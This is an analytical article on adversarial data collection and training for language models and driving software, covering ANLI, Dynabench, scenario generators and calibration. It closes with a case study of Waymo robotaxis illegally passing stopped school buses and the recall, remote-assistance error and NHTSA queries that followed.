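BERT and RoBERTa were leading language models at the time but are tiny by present standards. The percentages are shares of all the statements people wrote. The slight rise in round 3 comes from new kinds of text, such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages, the only source in earlier rounds, confirmed errors fell to 6.92%.

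The checking step was essential because people did not confirm 38% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 and about half in the later rounds. As the model improves, it makes fewer real errors while writers keep making mistakes, so a larger share of the apparent errors is false. Developers who mine driving data with a good detector face the same problem.

Facebook's AI researchers later built Dynabench, a website where people could attack models on several language tasks in this way. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares three versions of the procedure over many rounds. In the first, the model changes after every round; in the second, it stays fixed; and in the third, the writers see no model.

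### What the finds owe to the model and the writers

The writers in Nie and colleagues' study could see how their wording changed the model's probabilities, which steered them towards that model's weaknesses. The researchers tried to limit this in rounds 2 and 3 by switching at random between several versions of RoBERTa. The resulting test sets were still harder for RoBERTa than for another model trained on the same data.

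| Model, trained on all three rounds | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) | MNLI, an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |

RoBERTa was more accurate than XLNet on the ordinary test and on the statements written against BERT, but XLNet was more accurate on the statements written against RoBERTa, in rounds 2 and 3. Choosing between the models on those two rounds alone would have meant picking the less accurate one for ordinary use.

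Some of the failures did carry over to a model that no writer had attacked. This RoBERTa model, which had no adversarial training, scored 25.4% on round 2 and 22.1% on round 3, below the 33% expected from guessing. The writers had found weaknesses of the RoBERTa family as well as quirks of single versions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also reports that such tests tend to lower the attacked model's score the most, but describes two attacked models as too few for a firm conclusion.

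The examples collected also depend on the people who write them. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that writers first try many kinds of reasoning and then settle on whatever the current model finds hardest, such as statements about numbers. Payment encourages this, since writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error and had no reason to abandon a trick that worked. Writers' knowledge also affects the examples they produce. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote examples themselves and examined how a passage's topic affected how hard it was to fool the model.

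Nie and colleagues measured the effect of writers' habits by reserving some writers for the test set. Before any adversarial training, BERT scored 19.9% on the reserved writers' statements and 19.8% on the whole test set, so those statements were no harder than the rest. After training on all three rounds and the ordinary data, it scored 44.2% on the reserved writers' statements and 49.3% overall. RoBERTa and XLNet showed similar gaps of 4.0 and 3.1 points, so all three models had partly learned how particular people write.

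## Training on the hazardous examples

The language models trained on adversarial statements partly learned how particular people write. The city car could similarly learn to handle the smoke on only one test track, or become so cautious that it brakes for steam from a drain. Developers therefore have to test whether retraining removed a hazard, using a comparison that shows the effect of the hazardous examples.

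### Four ways to use the examples

Training tries to reduce the average error, and the simplest way to give a rare hazard more influence on that average is to add examples of it. Suppose the city car's developers have 12 recordings of pedestrians in smoke among a million ordinary ones. Adding another 988 would raise the share of smoke recordings from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Developers can also keep the 12 recordings and multiply the error on each by 83. Smoke then has about the same weight in the average, but the model still trains on only 12 pedestrians, and a large network can memorise them. Weighting works better when a hazard has many varied recordings that ordinary driving would otherwise outweigh.

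A third option is to change the order of the examples, usually from easy to hard, called a curriculum. A policy that crashes in every difficult scenario early in training learns little about which actions would have been better.

Finally, a program can generate new cases against the current model during training, so that the cases don't become too easy as the model improves. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, describe this as a two-player game:

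max_θ min_ψ E[J(θ, φ)],

where θ stands for the driving program's parameters, ψ for the generator's, φ for a scenario that the generator produces and J for the reward that the driver can expect in it. The generator changes ψ to lower the reward, and the driver changes θ to raise it. Even a driver that wins this game is prepared only for attacks that the generator can produce.

### Turning ordinary recordings into emergencies

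Human drivers seldom have to swerve or brake hard, so recordings of their driving give a program few examples of either to learn from. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) made such examples from ordinary recordings. They built three-dimensional reconstructions of 53 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and put one recorded vehicle in each on a collision course with the car that carried the cameras. For every threat, a program also computed a path that avoided the crash by swerving or braking. This path served as the correct example for the planner, the part of the software that chooses where to drive.

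The team further trained two existing planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes. The generated scenarios supplied 3,789 frames and the ordinary scenes 4,031, so emergencies made up 48% of the training data. The main test was NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts a planner on a collision course and records whether it avoids the crash. The team ran each version of the planners 2,000 times. NeuroNCAP renders its images with different software from that used for the training scenarios, so a planner is unlikely to have succeeded by recognising rendering flaws.

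SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of 18 candidate paths. Before training, the team added nine evasive paths from the generated scenarios. They also tested the planner with this larger set without further training.

| Planner | Collisions, threat from the front | Collisions, stationary vehicle | Collisions, threat from the side | Collisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
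| SparseDrive, nine paths added, no training | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, nine paths added, after training | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, after training | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |

The second row, a control, shows that having evasive paths available made SparseDrive slightly worse until it learned when to choose them. Training then halved its collision rate, although it still hit about half of the vehicles that approached from the front. UniAD's overall improvement of 1.5 percentage points is about one standard error for samples of this size, so it could easily be chance. Theocharous and colleagues suspect that SparseDrive benefited from having explicit evasive paths, but did not test this.

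An open-loop test would have given a misleading picture of the two planners. On 20 generated scenarios held out of training, the average distance between UniAD's predicted position three seconds ahead and the reference path fell from 16.77 metres before training to 1.99 metres after it. SparseDrive's rose from 1.97 to 2.39 metres. But a planner can avoid a crash by taking a different path from the reference, or hit something while staying close to it.

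The experiment has no control trained for equally long on ordinary scenes alone, so some of SparseDrive's improvement might come from the extra training itself. That effect is probably small, since the planner had already learned from nuScenes. The choice of which checkpoint to report is a more serious concern. SparseDrive's closed-loop driving was best after two of the five passes through the training data and then declined, and the team reported the result from the second pass. If they used NeuroNCAP to choose that checkpoint, the reported 28.2% makes the planner look somewhat better than it is. The decline also suggests that the planner soon overfits when trained on 100 scenarios.

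### Scenarios a driver can learn from

Suppose a van comes out of a blind spot and hits the city car no matter what the car does. Every action then earns about the same poor reward, so the rewards don't separate good driving from bad. After enough such scenarios, the car may learn to drive timidly everywhere. Training scenarios therefore need to be solvable, just as test scenarios do.

Mei and colleagues tested the idea in the MetaDrive simulator with traffic recorded by Waymo, using 382 scenes for training and 98 for testing. The driving program learned by trial and error under three conditions. The first used only the unmodified recordings. The second added attacks from CAT, the earlier generator that SAGE's developers used for comparison, and the third added attacks from a generator that had learned to leave the driver a way to avoid a crash.

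A fourth condition added weighting to the choice of scenarios. Every 25,000 steps, a separate network predicted the driver's chance of success in each scenario, and the training program then chose scenarios with a probability proportional to 1 minus that chance. If the predictions for three scenarios are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the program picks them 7%, 33% and 60% of the time. A scenario with an unavoidable crash would get the highest weight, so the method needs solvable scenarios.

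| Training scenarios | Crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crash rate in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| With CAT's attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| With solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
| With solvable attacks, weighted by predicted difficulty | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across repeated training runs. Training on solvable attacks worked better than training on CAT's attacks in both kinds of traffic, but the 1.2-point difference in ordinary traffic is less than half the standard deviation across runs that used solvable attacks. The 2.5-point difference in adversarial traffic is more convincing. Combining solvable attacks with weighting gives the clearest improvement.

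The gap may be small because few of the scenarios were unsolvable to start with. An automatic expert driver could survive 96.05% of the generator's scenarios before the generator learned to leave a way out, and 99.87% afterwards. The expert knew exactly where every other vehicle would go, so a real driver might have crashed in some of the scenarios it survived. Unsolvable cases may have been more common in CAT's attacks, because CAT picks the most dangerous of the available paths.

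Mei and colleagues also report that the full method needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%. This threshold favours their method because CAT's final crash rate was 15.95%, and it fell below 16% only after about 950,000 of the million steps allowed. With a slightly higher threshold, the saving might have been much smaller.

### The order of the scenarios

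In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different mixtures of training scenarios instead of assuming that training should run from easy to hard. In each of 12 rounds, they trained ten copies of a driver on different mixtures for 25,000 steps, then built the next round's mixtures from those that had produced the best drivers. The drivers kept what they had learned from one round to the next.

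The team derived a fixed six-stage programme from the successful mixtures. The stages cover, in order, dense traffic in which vehicles follow one another closely, smooth control, fast and crowded interactions, unusual road layouts, wide safety margins, and calm traffic. The traffic is most demanding in the third stage.

Ye and colleagues compared this programme with others by training five new drivers on each. Every driver trained for up to 300,000 steps on scenarios derived from the same 400 Waymo recordings.

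| Training programme | Collisions, Waymo scenes | Collisions, nuScenes scenes | Left the road, nuScenes scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 18.20% | 22.17% | 9.40% |
| Easy to hard | 15.20% | 22.89% | 9.16% |
| CAT's attacks | 16.20% | 20.00% | 10.60% |
| Six stages | 13.20% | 21.93% | 5.30% |

The six-stage programme earned the highest overall score, 82.71 out of 100, compared with 80.09 for CAT. On the nuScenes scenes, its advantage came mainly from keeping the car on the road. It did not clearly reduce collisions there, because the standard deviation between runs was almost five points. All methods had the same amount of training, but that total excludes the 3 million steps used to search for the programme. Developers could reuse the programme for many later drivers without repeating the search, but only if the same order suits them. The comparison did not test this for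 other learning algorithms or simulators, because every driver used the same ones.

### Overfitting to one attacker

Nie and colleagues also used SAGE, their generator with an adjustable attack strength, to train drivers. They tested each trained driver against attacks from three generators, including the two not used in its training.

| Driver trained on | Collisions, SAGE's attacks | Collisions, CAT's attacks | Collisions, fixed-rule attacks |
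|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| SAGE's attacks | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT's attacks | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Fixed-rule attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

In each column, the driver that trained against that generator has the lowest collision rate. The CAT-trained driver's rate was 29.8% on CAT's attacks but 37% and 38.9% on those of the other two generators, so testing it only on CAT's attacks would have missed the higher rates. Still, every driver with adversarial training did better than the one without it against all three generators, so much of what the drivers learned carried over. The CAT-trained driver's lead over the SAGE-trained driver on CAT's attacks is also only 0.9 percentage points, far less than the spread between runs.

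Of the three drivers trained on attacks, SAGE's had the most even results. The attacks gradually became stronger and more frequent during its training, and Nie and colleagues think this range of strengths kept it from specialising in one pattern. Developers could also train on attacks from several generators and reserve another for testing. That test would still be fairly narrow if the generators were as alike as these three, which all send a vehicle at the car in traffic from the same collection of recordings. It would not cover a different kind of hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden by smoke.

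The same caution applies to the training results for ScenGE, which uses a language model to invent threats. Liu and colleagues trained a driver on eight routes for each type of traffic situation and tested it on two others. It collided in 3.1% of the test runs after training on ScenGE's scenarios, in 4.3% after training on the best earlier method's, and in 13.5% to 21.6% after training on the other four methods'. They describe the 3.1% as the size of the reduction, but in their table it is the collision rate. If ScenGE also supplied the test scenes, its driver had the same advantage as those in the table above, because it was tested on scenes from the generator it had trained on.

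All the results on collisions after retraining come from simulation. Liu and colleagues also tested their retrained driver on 2,700 real images from nuScenes, where its chosen paths came 21.7% closer to the recorded ones. That test was open-loop, and UniAD's results show how little an improvement in such a test can mean. Liu and colleagues' trials with a real vehicle on a closed road tested whether the scenarios were dangerous and did not involve the retrained driver. The earlier Waymo experiment on rare vehicles used real recordings throughout, but it measured whether a detector found large vehicles, which is only one part of driving past them safely.

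### Three experiments with text

Researchers ran better-controlled experiments on adversarial training data with language models in 2021 and 2022, when the models were far weaker than today's. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned paid workers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Random assignment rules out one group having attracted better writers. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests than models trained on the ordinary questions, but they did worse on a varied collection of tests from outside the training material.

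*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports a more favourable result. It compares ordinary statements with statements written to fool either a fixed model or a regularly updated one. In each of 20 rounds, workers wrote 550 statements of each kind, all about the same ten passages. For the final test, the researchers and several colleagues wrote about 1,000 more statements on those passages without trying to fool any particular model.

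For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. By round 20, training on statements written against the updated model worked better. It produced a model with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the ordinary statements gave an accuracy of about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but the researchers still judged them better value because fewer of them produced a more accurate model.

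The statements also improved ALBERT, a model that no worker had attacked. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements, and to 85.8% after training on those written against the updated model. But when the researchers tested their original model on two datasets with other passages, none of the three kinds of training had changed its accuracy much.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their main results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues used a single round of collection, and ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of the longer study. Neither study found that adversarial data helped on material from other sources. The gain in the longer study was on ten passages, each with about 700 training statements by the end, so the workers may have covered most of what anyone could reasonably ask about them. An ODD limits the material in a similar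 way, but any city street varies more than ten passages do.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, aimed instead to avoid even one catastrophic failure in use. The team trained a classifier to recognise story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and used it to filter the output of a story-writing model. They then attacked the classifier repeatedly, using examples people wrote unaided, examples people wrote with a rewriting tool, and automatic paraphrases of earlier successful attacks. They added the resulting examples to the training data.

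A slight loss of average accuracy may be acceptable for such a filter. If it rejects a harmless continuation, the story-writing model can produce another, but a single injury that gets through counts as a failure. An average over varied tests, like the one Kaushik and colleagues used, would be a poor measure of the project's success. The team presented *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* as an initial project and hoped later work would make the method robust enough for its goal.

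The home advantage that Nie and colleagues measured, and that Kaushik and colleagues had found earlier with questions, is likely to appear wherever one source supplies both the attacks and the tests, including in driving. The finding that adversarial data helped only after four rounds is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on the task, the amount of data in each round and the starting model. The text experiments were also open-loop, since a model's answer to one statement did not affect the next one. They can show that a model classifies more cases correctly, but not that a car would act on its classifications in time.

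### What a skewed mix does to a score

Training data with many hazards can make a model predict hazards too often. Suppose half of the city car's training cases contain a pedestrian in the road, but only 1 in 1,000 of the cases it meets in use does. Suppose also that the detector's scores are calibrated on the training mix, so that 900 of every 1,000 training cases with a score of 0.9 contain a pedestrian.

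In use, pedestrians are 500 times rarer than in training and empty roads are about twice as common, so the 900 pedestrians become 1.8 and the 100 empty roads become about 200. A score of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a 1.8 in 201.6 probability of a pedestrian, or about 0.9%.

In general, if s is the score, t is the share of hazards in training and r is their share in use, the odds of a hazard in use are

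[s ÷ (1 − s)] × [r ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ [t ÷ (1 − t)].

Odds of o correspond to a probability of o ÷ (1 + o).

| Score after training on half hazards | Probability of a hazard in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

Uncorrected scores lead to false alarms. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of pedestrians and for 1% of cases without a pedestrian. On the balanced training mix, 99% of its alarms are genuine. In a million real cases, 1,000 of which contain a pedestrian, it would detect 950 pedestrians and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. The detector's error rates are the same in both settings, but pedestrians are much rarer in the real cases.

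Developers can apply the formula to the finished detector's scores, which preserves the emphasis on hazards during training. They could instead use importance weights during training, here 0.002 for a case with a pedestrian and 1.998 for one without. These weights would restore the natural proportions in the average error, but they would remove most of the emphasis that the hazardous examples were collected to provide.

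The formula assumes that hazards in training look like those in use and differ only in frequency. Adversarial collection breaks this assumption because it favours the pedestrians that are hardest to detect, and staged smoke may not look like real smoke. Developers also have to know r. If pedestrians appear in 1 of every 10,000 cases instead of 1 in 1,000, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.09%. Developers therefore need representative held-out data to check the corrected probabilities.

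Even a correct probability of 0.9% can justify braking. If a missed pedestrian costs m and needless braking costs f, braking has the lower expected cost when the probability p satisfies

p > f ÷ (f + m).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake at any probability above about 0.1%, which in the example corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.5. A team that brakes at an uncorrected score of 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, perhaps without having thought about it. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the right threshold is about 1%, or an uncorrected score of 0.91. It is better to correct the scores first and then choose the threshold deliberately, so that the proportions of the training data don't determine how cautious the car is.

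The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the car responds. In the example, the car would brake unnecessarily more than ten times for every pedestrian it detected, and another vehicle might hit it from behind. Easing off the accelerator does much less harm, so the car can do that at a much lower probability of a hazard and save hard braking for clearer cases. Waymo's June 2026 software worked this way, slowing the car when it might be in a construction zone.

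### Keeping ordinary performance

A planner outputs a path, with no score to correct afterwards, so if too many emergencies in training make it swerve or stop too readily, developers have to change the training. This may have happened to SparseDrive. After it trained on a mix containing 48% emergencies, its error three seconds ahead on ordinary nuScenes scenes rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its open-loop collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. UniAD trained on the same mix and hardly changed on either measure, so the proportion of emergencies can't fully explain the decline. SparseDrive's new evasive paths may have contributed.

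Theocharous and colleagues took several precautions against such a loss. They included as many ordinary scenes as emergencies, left the parts of the network that process camera images unchanged, and for SparseDrive kept the version from before the decline. They did not test these measures separately, so the experiment can't show which helped.

SAGE's training results show why the collision rate alone is not enough to judge a driver. Against SAGE's attacks, the driver trained on fixed-rule attacks collided in 33% of runs, close to the 31% for SAGE's own driver. But it drove 32% slower than the driver trained on unaltered recordings and completed 50% of its routes on average, compared with 62% for the driver trained on recordings. CAT's driver was 22% slower than the driver trained on recordings and completed 58%, while SAGE's was slightly faster and completed 69%. Nie and colleagues report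 that SAGE's driver also did best overall in unaltered traffic, and they credit the gradual increase in attacks. But SAGE's attacks also involved much less unnatural driving than CAT's, so the schedule was not the only difference in the drivers' training.

Adversarial training does not have to make ordinary driving worse. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, the crash rate in ordinary traffic fell from 18.65% to 11.80%. But a driver that crashes in almost a fifth of ordinary scenes can learn a lot from nearly any extra practice. A commercial robotaxi crashes far less often, so the same kind of training could do it more harm than good. None of these experiments used a driver of that quality.

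### Wrong labels in rare cases

When a condition is rare, even a low labelling error rate can make most of its labelled examples wrong. Suppose 100 frames out of 10 million show smoke, and the labelling software finds all of them but also marks 1 in every 10,000 of the other frames as smoke. That adds about 1,000 wrong labels, so about 91% of the "smoke" examples contain no smoke. If the developers then give the "smoke" examples 100 times more weight in training, the mislabelled frames get 100 times more weight too.

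People can check all 1,100 marked frames in a day or two, far less work than checking 10 million. But this check does not find frames where the software missed smoke. Those frames stay in the data as ordinary street scenes and train the model to ignore smoke. Developers can find some of them by searching for unmarked frames that resemble the confirmed ones.

Adversarial examples need more checking than ordinary ones. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, the researchers kept a statement only if all three people agreed on its label, or four out of five did after a disagreement, and they also removed nonsense. They discarded 30% of the statements written without a model and 37% of those written against the updated model. Theocharous and colleagues rejected 71 of 259 selected scenarios (27%) after automatic checks and a visual inspection. Neither team compared the result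 with training on the unchecked examples, so these figures don't show how much the checks improved the models.

The label for an emergency is a manoeuvre, which is harder to check than the outline of a pedestrian. The program that computed the evasive paths for SparseDrive and UniAD did not fully model how a car moves, so a path could require more grip than a wet road provides. A more detailed simulation of the tyres and brakes could catch such cases before training. There may also be several good responses to an emergency, and a planner that brakes safely will appear wrong if the labelled manoeuvre is a swerve. Scoring several paths for each scene, as raters did for the Waymo dataset of unusual driving, reduces this problem.

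## A worked case: Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off. Public documents describe a software release, then a fix, a staged session with school buses, and further violations. More data could have corrected only some of the known causes.

A US school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on a two-lane road without a median, while the rules for wider roads vary. Stopped buses are common on school days, so this part of the ODD is much easier to record than smoke. It is hazardous mainly because a failure could harm a small child.

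### A change in the prediction software

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The driverless software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. While a car was yielding to a stopped school bus, the software could now classify the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

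NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes footage from Austin, Texas, of a November incident in which a Waymo car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student had left the road.

The priority features were older than the fault, which Waymo says appeared only with the August release. The previous version could therefore have passed thorough tests without revealing how the new one would behave. Developers need to repeat such tests after every release, including releases that change nothing specific to school buses.

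More pictures of school buses would not have corrected this fault, because the cars had already recognised the hazard well enough to slow down or stop, as in the drive onto a flooded road. Recordings of what a bus does after it stops might have improved the predictions, but Waymo's report does not specify what the new method got wrong or whether that method learned from data. Waymo instead changed the cars' priorities, so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with active signals. A car should then wait even when its prediction is wrong, as long as it recognises the signals.

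### Eight weeks to a fix

The first event Waymo attributes to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of cars passing buses with extended arms and identified the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems, on 10 December, after it had installed the fix.

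Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

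Waymo explained the Atlanta incident differently, telling ConsumerAffairs (*How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*) that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible. More data might well have helped here, because a car could learn to recognize an unloading bus by the children beside it and by the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper.

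The priority fault also leaves some of the Austin violations unexplained. The school district's bus cameras recorded 19 between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's violations had another cause or one Waymo had not yet established. Atlanta's schools told Blad they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that Waymo's cars sometimes passed stopped buses before the August release.

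The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., which would have narrowed the ODD by about eight hours on every school day. Waymo refused, according to Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, in The Texas Tribune (2026). The company restricted its cars in 2026 after they drove onto a flooded road and into freeway construction zones, but in Austin it relied on the software fix.

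On 20 November, the district's lawyer complained to Waymo that five more violations had occurred after the company announced, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates were in place. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the lawyer's conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The five violations are weak evidence for that conclusion because they probably all happened by 14 November, when the district's list of 19 ends, and the fix did not reach the last cars until 17 November. The violations in December and January are stronger evidence because all the cars had the fix by then.

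### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo the use of a parking lot and school buses. He provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. The session lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff had done everything Waymo asked.

Hafezizadeh described the session as a test of the cars' software. Waymo called it "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement to Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). A test would have measured how well the existing software behaved, whereas data collection could at best improve a later version. The district may have expected an assessment of the existing software that Waymo never intended to give.

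The session was sensible as targeted collection because it covered seven makes of bus, and a parked bus can flash its lights for as long as the engineers need. The recordings would be most useful if Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise active signals, and less useful for the priority fault, which arose from the cars' predictions of what other vehicles would do in traffic.

Four hours would have been far too short for a test. Suppose each of the two cars had approached a bus every two minutes and never made a mistake. By the 3/n rule, those 240 trials would at best show that the failure rate was below about 1.25%, because the rule assumes independent trials and repeated approaches to seven buses in one parking lot are not independent. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". At 2,000 encounters a week,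 a 1.25% failure rate would mean 25 failures a week.

Waymo said that it was "reviewing these learnings", but it has not made public what the cars recorded, whether it trained on the recordings or which software version used them. The district reported further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. These violations do not show that the data were useless. Waymo's urgent fix in November reached the last car 18 days after the committee's decision, so the cars that passed buses in mid-December were probably running software made without the session's data.

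### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The 12 January violation is the best documented of these. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

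The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the driverless cars from a distance. A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, bringing the total to six cars, and nobody crashed.

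The weather, light and road were ordinary, so these conditions would probably have counted as covered in a tally of filled bins. The car did the right thing until it received a wrong answer from a person. More images of school buses could not have corrected that answer, but they might have made the question unnecessary if the car sent it because it could not identify the signals. The NTSB's account does not explain why the car sent the question.

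Another remedy would be to keep the car stopped whenever its cameras showed an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replied, though the car would then sometimes wait behind a bus with a broken arm. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) of 3 December, for the criteria by which a car or a remote assistant decides that the car may proceed past a stopped bus.

A wrong answer can do further damage if developers later use it as a label. The recording from East Oltorf Street would then be labeled in the training data as a bus without active signals, and the next version would learn the agent's mistake from it. It is not publicly known whether Waymo uses its agents' answers as labels.

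### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By mid-January the Austin district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, and by March it had issued 25 tickets. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the November update. The district's figures also suggest an improvement: its cameras recorded a violation about every four and a half days up to 14 November and about every 12 days in the following two months. If about three weeks of those two months were school holidays, the later interval is eight days, which is still longer than before. But the later figure is based on only five violations, and the number of buses the cars met in each period is unknown.

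Waymo also made a stronger claim when Peña told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the November updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers in this important area". In January he said Waymo was confident that its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

To check this, an outsider would need the number of violations and the number of encounters, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers in the same places. The district's tickets provide part of the violation count. The figure of "thousands" of encounters a week is too vague to use, and it covers the whole country, while the 24 violations come from one district. Waymo has also not explained what it counts as an encounter. If it counts buses that are merely driving past, and only one encounter in ten involves a bus with its stop arm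 out, the failure rate in those encounters is ten times the rate found by dividing violations by all encounters.

In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA rightly asked how many times each of Waymo's vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's reply was due on 20 January 2026, but no such count is public.

The district's own comparison with human drivers has a similar weakness. Pickford told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. But a ticket goes to the owner of the car, and Waymo owns a whole fleet. One family car may meet a stopped bus a few times a month, so even a driver who learned nothing from the first ticket might well avoid a second. Pickford's complaint that the cars "were not learning" is fairer in another respect, because all the cars run much the same software, and a fault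 found in one is likely to be present in the rest until Waymo changes the software.

Waymo also says its vehicles have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure covers driving in general, so it is weak evidence of how the vehicles respond when a child steps out from in front of a bus. The absence of collisions in the school bus incidents is also weak evidence of safety. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States, and Fox 7 Austin quotes NHTSA's count of 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023. If the estimate holds for all ten years, that is about one death for every 12 million illegal passes, so a few dozen passes without a collision would be expected from careful and careless drivers alike.

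Children were visible in videos of seven of the first 22 recorded cases, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed down but did not come to a complete stop while an adult and a child were crossing in front of it.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate and is not a finding that it failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the query's opening document, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The total is confidential and does not appear in the document.

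This is more serious than the district's figures, in which most violations came before the fix. If NHTSA counted all 19 of those, it must also know of at least 20 later incidents. Austin has made only a handful of later incidents public, so one district's tickets are evidently a poor guide to the total.

The rate of incidents may not have risen, even though most of them came after the fix. The August release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even without the summer holidays, the later period contains several times as many school days. Waymo had also started service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston by March. If the cars were half as likely as before to pass a stopped school bus but met four times as many, two thirds of the incidents would still come after the fix.

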